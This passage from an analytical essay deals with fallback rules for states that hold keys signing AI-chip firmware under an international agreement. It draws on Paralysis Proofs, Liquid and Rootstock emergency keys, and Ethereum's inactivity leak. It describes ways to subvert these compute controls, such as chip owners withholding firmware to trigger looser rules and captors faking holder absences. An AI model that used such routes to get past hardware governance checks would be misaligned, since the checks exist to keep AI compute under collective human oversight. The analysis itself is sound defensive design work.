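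A second copy or a set of recovery shares works even after the number of holders has fallen below k, because it restores a key that the chips already accept. If C1 had kept either, it could have rejoined the five survivors in March and brought them back to six. But C1 would have had to prepare it before the fire, and neither helps if the state itself is gone. Both kinds of repair are therefore useful, and the agreement could require every state to have a tested backup before its key goes on the chips, and require the holders to replace any share that fails a monthly test, even if only one has failed.

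## Backup holders and thresholds that fall after silence

A spare copy of a key is no use once the state that owned it has dissolved or an occupier has every copy. If such losses leave fewer than k holders, signing can resume only if the chips already contain a rule for that situation. The rule could lower k or give a vote to a backup holder, a party that has no say until others go missing.

If the threshold is 6 of 9 and four holders are gone, a backup holder lets the five survivors reach six votes, and a thief still needs six keys. A fallback threshold of 5 lets the survivors sign without trusting an outsider, but a thief then needs only five keys, which means just one more if they have already seized the four missing ones.

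The next table uses the earlier invented risks (10% for loss and 5% for capture, all independent), and the backup holder faces the same risks as everyone else. In the last row, the threshold starts at 9 of 9, and the chips drop each absent holder from the count until six are left.

| Rule | Signing fails | Captors can sign, if only real absences count | Captors can sign, if they can fake absences |
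|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9, no fallback | 0.83% | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
| 6 of 9, plus one backup vote | 0.16% | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 6 of 9, falling to 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 9 of 9, dropping absent holders down to six | 0.83% | 1 in 700 million | 1 in 870,000 |

If nobody can fake an absence, a fallback makes failure five to nine times less likely with almost no loss of safety. The last rule is as reliable as 6 of 9, but captors are about 800 times less likely to succeed because they need the key of every remaining holder. That protection disappears if captors can make three live holders look absent, so most of a fallback's value depends on what triggers it.

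### What sets off the fallback

The simplest trigger is elapsed time. A chip measures how long it has gone without a new approval and accepts the lower threshold after, say, 60 days. But signing can also stop because the holders disagree. Under 6 of 9, five colluding states could refuse to sign, and the other four would be too few to sign without them. If the threshold falls to 5 after 60 days, the five could then sign whatever they liked, so the rule is effectively 5 of 9 with a delay.

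The remaining holders could instead sign a declaration that another holder is gone. They can use evidence that no chip could assess, such as reports of a coup. However, Zhang and colleagues point out a paradox in any such rule. If all but one of the holders can sign when the last one is missing, they can pretend that it is missing, so they never needed its signature. If a declaration by five holders lets the same five sign updates, the rule is 5-of-9 without even a delay. If the declaration needs six signatures, it adds nothing, because six holders can already change the list. A declaration is therefore useful only if it permits something narrower than an ordinary update.

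In a challenge, the other holders publish a demand for the missing holder's signature, and the fallback takes effect only if no answer arrives in time. A holder that is still active can stop the fallback with one signature, so it would be wrongly declared absent only if it never received the challenge, couldn't use its key, or couldn't deliver its reply.

### How a Paralysis Proof works

Zhang and colleagues built their method on a challenge of this kind. Their *Paralysis Proof* is evidence that a key holder did not answer a public challenge. They began with a real request from an acquaintance who owned a large amount of bitcoin with two business partners. The partners wanted all three to approve every payment, but they worried that one of them might lose a key or die in a car accident.

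Suppose the partners are A, B and C, and B seems to have disappeared. The procedure has four steps:

1. A or C accuses B of being absent.
2. A challenge to B goes onto a public blockchain, where B can see it.
3. Everyone waits for a fixed period, which was about 24 hours in the authors' test.
4. If B answers, B keeps its place. If B does not, A and C can move the money without it.

On Bitcoin, the challenge is a payment of 0.00001 bitcoin, which the authors call a life signal. B can spend it immediately, but a trusted program can spend it only after 144 more blocks, or about a day. The program also prepares a transaction that moves the partners' money, 5,000 bitcoin in the authors' example, to an address that A and C control. That transaction must also spend the life signal, so B can permanently block it by spending the life signal first, without contacting the program.

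Zhang and colleagues tested both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network. A user who answered a false accusation stayed in the wallet, and the network accepted the removal of a silent user only after the day had passed. The program took about 10 milliseconds to prepare an accusation in a 100-user wallet. On Ethereum, the whole scheme fitted into a 156-line smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

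The authors describe this change as 3 of 3 becoming 2 of 3. Under an ordinary 2-of-3 rule, any two partners could sign, but here only A and C can sign, and both of them must. C keeps the veto it had before B disappeared. If C then disappears too, the authors' example lets A sign alone. Designers of a chip agreement would presumably stop lowering the threshold well before that point.

### Why a majority of four can't become a majority of three

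Suppose there are four partners and a majority of them, three, must sign. If D disappears, Zhang and colleagues' rules don't allow the other three to continue with two signatures, even though two is a majority of three.

With D gone, A, B and C must all sign to reach three, so each of them can block a payment. If the threshold fell to two, a majority of the survivors, A and B could spend the money over C's objection, and C would have lost its veto only because D disappeared. The only safe course is to keep the threshold at three, which the survivors can still meet.

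Zhang and colleagues call a policy *privilege-preserving* if it never switches to a rule that some of the live holders could satisfy without the others. They also want the policy to end a paralysis whenever this condition allows. For the nine states under 6 of 9, this means the rule shouldn't change while at least six remain. If only five remain, it should change to 5 of 5. A rule of 4 of 5 would let four of them overrule the fifth, and a rule of 5 of 9 would leave the four missing keys on the list, where an enemy might use them.

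Six survivors could still agree to lower the threshold, as in the earlier example where they changed it to 4 of 6. Each survivor would then give up its own veto by choice, whereas an automatic rule would take the veto from a state that had not consented.

### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues' scheme tolerates an attacker who controls any number of the players and almost the whole network. But it requires a public channel where anyone can post and read messages within a known time and nobody can delete anything. They use a blockchain for this. The scheme also needs a smart contract or trusted hardware to enforce the result. For Bitcoin, they chose Intel SGX, a protected area inside some processors.

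Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from SGX, and in the basic design the key it holds could move all the money by itself. The paper therefore suggests a different version for partners who want to survive only one loss. The wallet becomes 3 of 4, and the protected hardware holds the fourth key and uses it only when someone presents a Paralysis Proof. A thief who extracts that key still needs signatures from two partners. The hardware is a backup holder in the sense used here, because k stays at 3 and an extra vote becomes available.

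The paper also explains why a simpler design fails. In that design, the protected program sends B a challenge, starts a timer and removes B if no reply arrives. But the program's messages pass through the surrounding computer, so whoever runs that computer can discard B's reply. They can also restore the program to an earlier state, or show it a false copy of the blockchain that lacks the reply.

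An AI chip in a data centre is in much the same position. The flexHEG design includes a clock and protection against returning to older versions, but the chip's owner still controls the cable. Under an elapsed-time rule, an owner who dislikes a strict new ruleset could withhold it. After 60 days without a release, the chip would accept looser rules from five friendly states, even though other chips were receiving new releases every month.

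A challenge doesn't solve this problem for a disconnected chip. It works for bitcoin because the money exists only on the public blockchain, so an attacker who removes B on a private copy gains nothing. A chip's rules are inside the chip, so an attacker only needs a false record that the chip accepts.

The designers could make the chip require evidence of silence, such as a dated statement from several independent witnesses that the waiting period had ended without a reply. But enough dishonest witnesses could then remove any holder from that chip's list, so choosing the witnesses would be almost as sensitive as choosing the holders. If the other holders served as the witnesses, their statement would again be a declaration by the holders.

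### States that can't answer

Three business partners can reasonably promise to check a blockchain every day, but a state under attack may fail to answer for weeks even though it still exists and its key is intact. Its ministry may have moved, its officials may be in hiding, or the only working module may be in a city under siege. Sanctions could also stop the companies that normally carry its messages from serving it.

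A key holder that accuses another of being absent may have caused the absence. Suppose A, B and C must all sign, and A is at war with B. Without a fallback, bombing B's signing centre stops everyone from signing, including A. If the threshold instead falls to two when a holder fails to answer a challenge within 24 hours, A has a military reason to attack B's key. A can bomb the centre, cut B's communications and accuse B of being absent. A day later, A needs only C's agreement to rewrite the rules for B's chips.

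Holders would be harder to silence if the agreement accepted replies through many routes. A signature is a small file even in a quantum-resistant scheme, so an embassy could deliver it on a drive or a ship could send it by satellite. A spare key kept abroad would let an exiled government reply. These precautions help in most crises, but an enemy strong enough to occupy a country may also be able to intimidate the state that keeps its spare key.

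A challenge handles refusal well, because a holder that objects to an update can answer the challenge, still refuse to sign, and so keep its veto. Zhang and colleagues also describe an extended version in which a custodian that rejects valid requests counts as absent. That rule suits a company with a duty to serve its customers, but applied to states, it would treat a state that objects as if it had disappeared.

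A captured key causes the opposite mistake. An occupier who has B's key can answer every challenge in B's name, so B would never count as absent, and removing the captured key would still take k signatures.

### Two sides that each declare the other absent

In a war between blocs, each side may stop hearing from the other. Suppose that bloc A, C1 and C2 (five holders) can communicate among themselves, and so can bloc B and C3 (four holders). Each group challenges the other and hears nothing. If absent holders drop out of the count, the five can soon sign for the chips on their side, and the four can do the same on theirs. Everyone has followed the procedure, but there are now two lists of holders and two sets of rules.

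Ethereum accepts a similar risk on purpose. Its *validators* are computers whose owners have deposited coins, and their votes count in proportion to the deposits. A block becomes final, meaning the network should never reverse it, when validators with two thirds of the deposits vote for it. If validators with more than a third of the deposits stop voting, no new blocks become final. After about half an hour, a penalty called the *inactivity leak* begins to shrink the deposits of validators that aren't voting, slowly at first and then faster. Eventually the active validators hold two thirds of the remaining deposits, and blocks become final again.

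This works well if the missing validators are really gone. But if a network failure has split the validators into two equal halves, each half treats the other as inactive and shrinks the other's deposits. After about three weeks, each half holds two thirds of the deposits on its own version of the record and starts finalising blocks. The two records conflict, and the software can't merge them when the connection returns, so people would have to choose one. Ethereum's designers apparently judged that three weeks was long enough for people to repair the network or agree on what to do, but a war between states could easily last longer.

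The chip agreement could prevent a double recovery by setting a minimum for the fallback threshold. If at least five of the original nine holders must sign, only one side of any split can continue. If the agreement must withstand two states signing for both sides, the minimum has to be six, by the same overlap condition as for ordinary approvals. Neither side of a 5–4 split could then write new rules. The threshold could therefore start at eight or nine and fall to six, but falling below six would give up protection that the holders need most during a war.

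In a split, extending the current firmware is less dangerous than signing new rules. If neither side can sign new rules, both can extend the old ones, and their chips will still follow the same rules when the split ends.

### Emergency keys on Liquid and Rootstock

Two networks connected to Bitcoin have used backup holders. One of them, Liquid, lets users trade tokens that stand for bitcoin. Fifteen companies each keep one key in a hardware module, and any 11 can release the bitcoin, so signing stops if five are gone. Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?* explains that Blockstream, the company that developed the technology, also has three emergency keys, which it stores offline around the world. Any two of these can move the bitcoin without any of the 15 companies.

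The emergency keys work only after a time lock on the coins expires. A new deposit gets a 28-day lock, and change from a withdrawal gets a 14-day lock. While the network is running, it sends coins that haven't moved for seven days back to its own wallet, which restarts the lock. If the network stopped, the first coins would become available to Blockstream after seven days and the last after 28.

In June 2020 some locks expired even though the network was running. Back (2020) writes in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* that the modules and the servers around them used different settings, so the network sometimes restarted a lock shortly after it expired instead of before. For 40 minutes, Blockstream's emergency keys could have moved 870 bitcoin, but nobody used them. James Prestwich, the outside developer who revealed the problem, put that period at about an hour, according to CoinDesk's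 *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*.

Blockstream already knew about the fault. It had postponed the repair when Liquid held only about 100 bitcoin, but by June the network held more than 2,000. Changing the modules' firmware required someone to handle each device, which pandemic lockdowns had made almost impossible. Back reports that engineers instead changed the software on the servers. This shortened the safety margin, because the emergency keys would now start to work seven days after a stoppage instead of the intended 14.

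The time lock measured how long coins had stayed in one place, which is only an indirect sign that signers are missing. An AI chip that measures the time since its last firmware update would have the same weakness. If a faulty release failed to restart the count, a backup holder could gain power over thousands of chips while all nine states were signing normally.

A deliberate pause can also start the countdown to backup control. The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026) recounts that on 6 September 2026 an attacker used a software bug to create about 4,000 unbacked tokens and exchange them for some $320 million in bitcoin. Nobody had stolen a key. Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) announced that the network was effectively paused, and the network began producing blocks again three days later. If the time locks still had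 their documented lengths, a pause of more than a week would have begun to make the reserves spendable with the emergency keys. States that deliberately let firmware expire in response to a new danger would also set off an elapsed-time trigger, and a backup holder could then undo their decision.

An upgrade called DynaFed was meant to let Liquid's members reassign or disable the emergency keys and lengthen the time locks. Blockstream's *Dynamic Federations (DynaFed)* dates the upgrade's activation to October 2021, almost five years before the attack.

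Rootstock, the other network, specified a much longer time lock, of about one year, before a group of emergency signers can move the bitcoin. The specification's text describes the group as 3 of 4, but its sample code requires 2 of 3. A more recent description by Rootstock names three recovery parties: the companies MoneyOnChain and RootstockLabs, and an individual, Jameson Lopp. Unlike Liquid's emergency keys, Rootstock's don't all belong to one company.

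Rootstock's *Emergency Multisig public keys* defines an emergency as the expiry of the time lock, but each signer decides independently whether the situation really is an emergency. It sets no procedure for detecting an emergency or telling the public. This human check would have helped in a case like Liquid's, where the lock expired by mistake. It may be less reliable among states, because a backup holder with an interest in the outcome would be judging its own right to act.

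Rootstock also has to restart its locks. In *Emergency Time-locks Refresh*, SDL (2021) proposed restarting them once coins had not moved for 26,000 blocks, or about six months. That would leave another six months to notice a failure, a far wider margin than Liquid had.

The emergency rule, which was meant to prevent frozen funds, itself stopped withdrawals while every signer was available. According to Rootstock's *Incident report RSK peg-out service outage*, this happened soon after the network first created coins that carried the rule. The latest Bitcoin software classified transactions with these coins as non-standard, so most computers on the Bitcoin network would not pass them on. Designers of a chip agreement should therefore test the fallback on a few real chips before relying on it, including a test in which nothing is wrong and signing continues.

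### How long to wait

A waiting period has to be long enough for a live holder to answer. *Reactive Key-Loss Protection in Blockchains*, by Blackshear, Chalkias and colleagues, proposes a design for ordinary cryptocurrency accounts that have no backup. Anyone can claim an account whose key seems lost, and the owner can cancel the claim by signing with the key. The paper recommends a wait of months or even years, because the owner may be away or the key may be in offline storage, and because an attacker would find it hard to block the owner's messages for that long.

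| System | Waiting period | Who gains power | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' test | 24 hours | The remaining owners | A reply from the accused owner |
| Liquid | 7 to 28 days | Blockstream | The network restarts the locks |
| Rootstock | About a year | Separate emergency signers | The network restarts the locks |
| Blackshear and colleagues | Months or years | The person who made the claim | A signature from the account's owner |

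Iraq occupied Kuwait for about seven months. If Kuwait had been a holder without a key abroad, a 28-day wait would have removed it even though it later returned, while a one-year wait would have preserved its vote. But a one-year wait that is acceptable for frozen coins may be too long for chips. Even with monthly releases, which leave the chips at least two months of operation when signing stops, a one-year wait could keep them locked for up to ten months.

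The agreement can avoid this conflict by giving different powers after different delays. After a month without enough signatures, backup holders could help extend the current firmware so the chips keep running. After a year and an unanswered public challenge, the remaining holders could drop the missing holder's key. A false alarm at the one-month mark would then let a backup holder prolong the old rules but not write new ones.

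Extending old rules can still do harm. Aarne and Petrie warn that a chip running on an extension can't detect that the holders have agreed on an update. Suppose extensions need four votes, and blocs A and C sign a stricter ruleset that bloc B wants to avoid. B's three states can't extend the old firmware alone, but they can with one backup holder. The backup holder therefore has to check with all nine states, or check a public record, before it signs. Each extension should also be short, perhaps one month, so that a mistake doesn't last.

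A backup holder that could extend the firmware alone would have the kind of power that Blockstream has over Liquid's reserves after a stoppage. Adding its vote to those of the survivors is safer, although the backup holder may then decide a close split and would attract pressure from both sides. Having two or three backup holders in different regions, with at most one of their votes counting, would make it harder to disable them all. It would also make it easier for a cheat to find one willing to cooperate, so the arrangement protects only against loss.

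### Notice, cancellation and return

Public notice is the easiest safeguard to add. The agreement could require a challenge to reach the accused state's capital, its embassies and the other eight governments before the waiting period begins. The other governments could help deliver the reply. Notice also exposes an accuser who knows that the holder is alive. But the waiting period protects nobody if a chip in a hidden data centre will accept a challenge that no government has seen.

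Cancellation should require only one signature, from the missing holder. Repeated accusations are a harder problem. If a live state has a 1% chance of missing any particular challenge, perhaps because a module is under repair, then yearly challenges would have about a 10% chance of removing it within a decade, and monthly challenges about a 70% chance.

Blackshear and colleagues discourage false claims by charging a fee that goes to the owner of the challenged account. In Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin version, a false accusation costs the accuser about as much as dismissing it costs the victim. Neither amount would deter a government. It might be better to bar a state from making another accusation for several years after one proves false. A missed monthly test should lead to an inquiry and a spare module, but never directly to removal.

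Zhang and colleagues also assume that an absent player never returns, which is a poor assumption for states. The chips could suspend a missing state's vote instead of deleting its key, and restore the vote as soon as the key signs again. But an occupier who eventually unlocked a captured module would also get the vote back. The agreement could instead require the survivors to approve each return, but they might then keep a rival out for good by withholding approval, much as the United States kept the WTO's Appellate Body empty. For most groups of rival states, suspension with automatic return seems better during the first year, when a new signature is most likely to come from the rightful government. After that, a returning state would need a new key and the survivors' approval.
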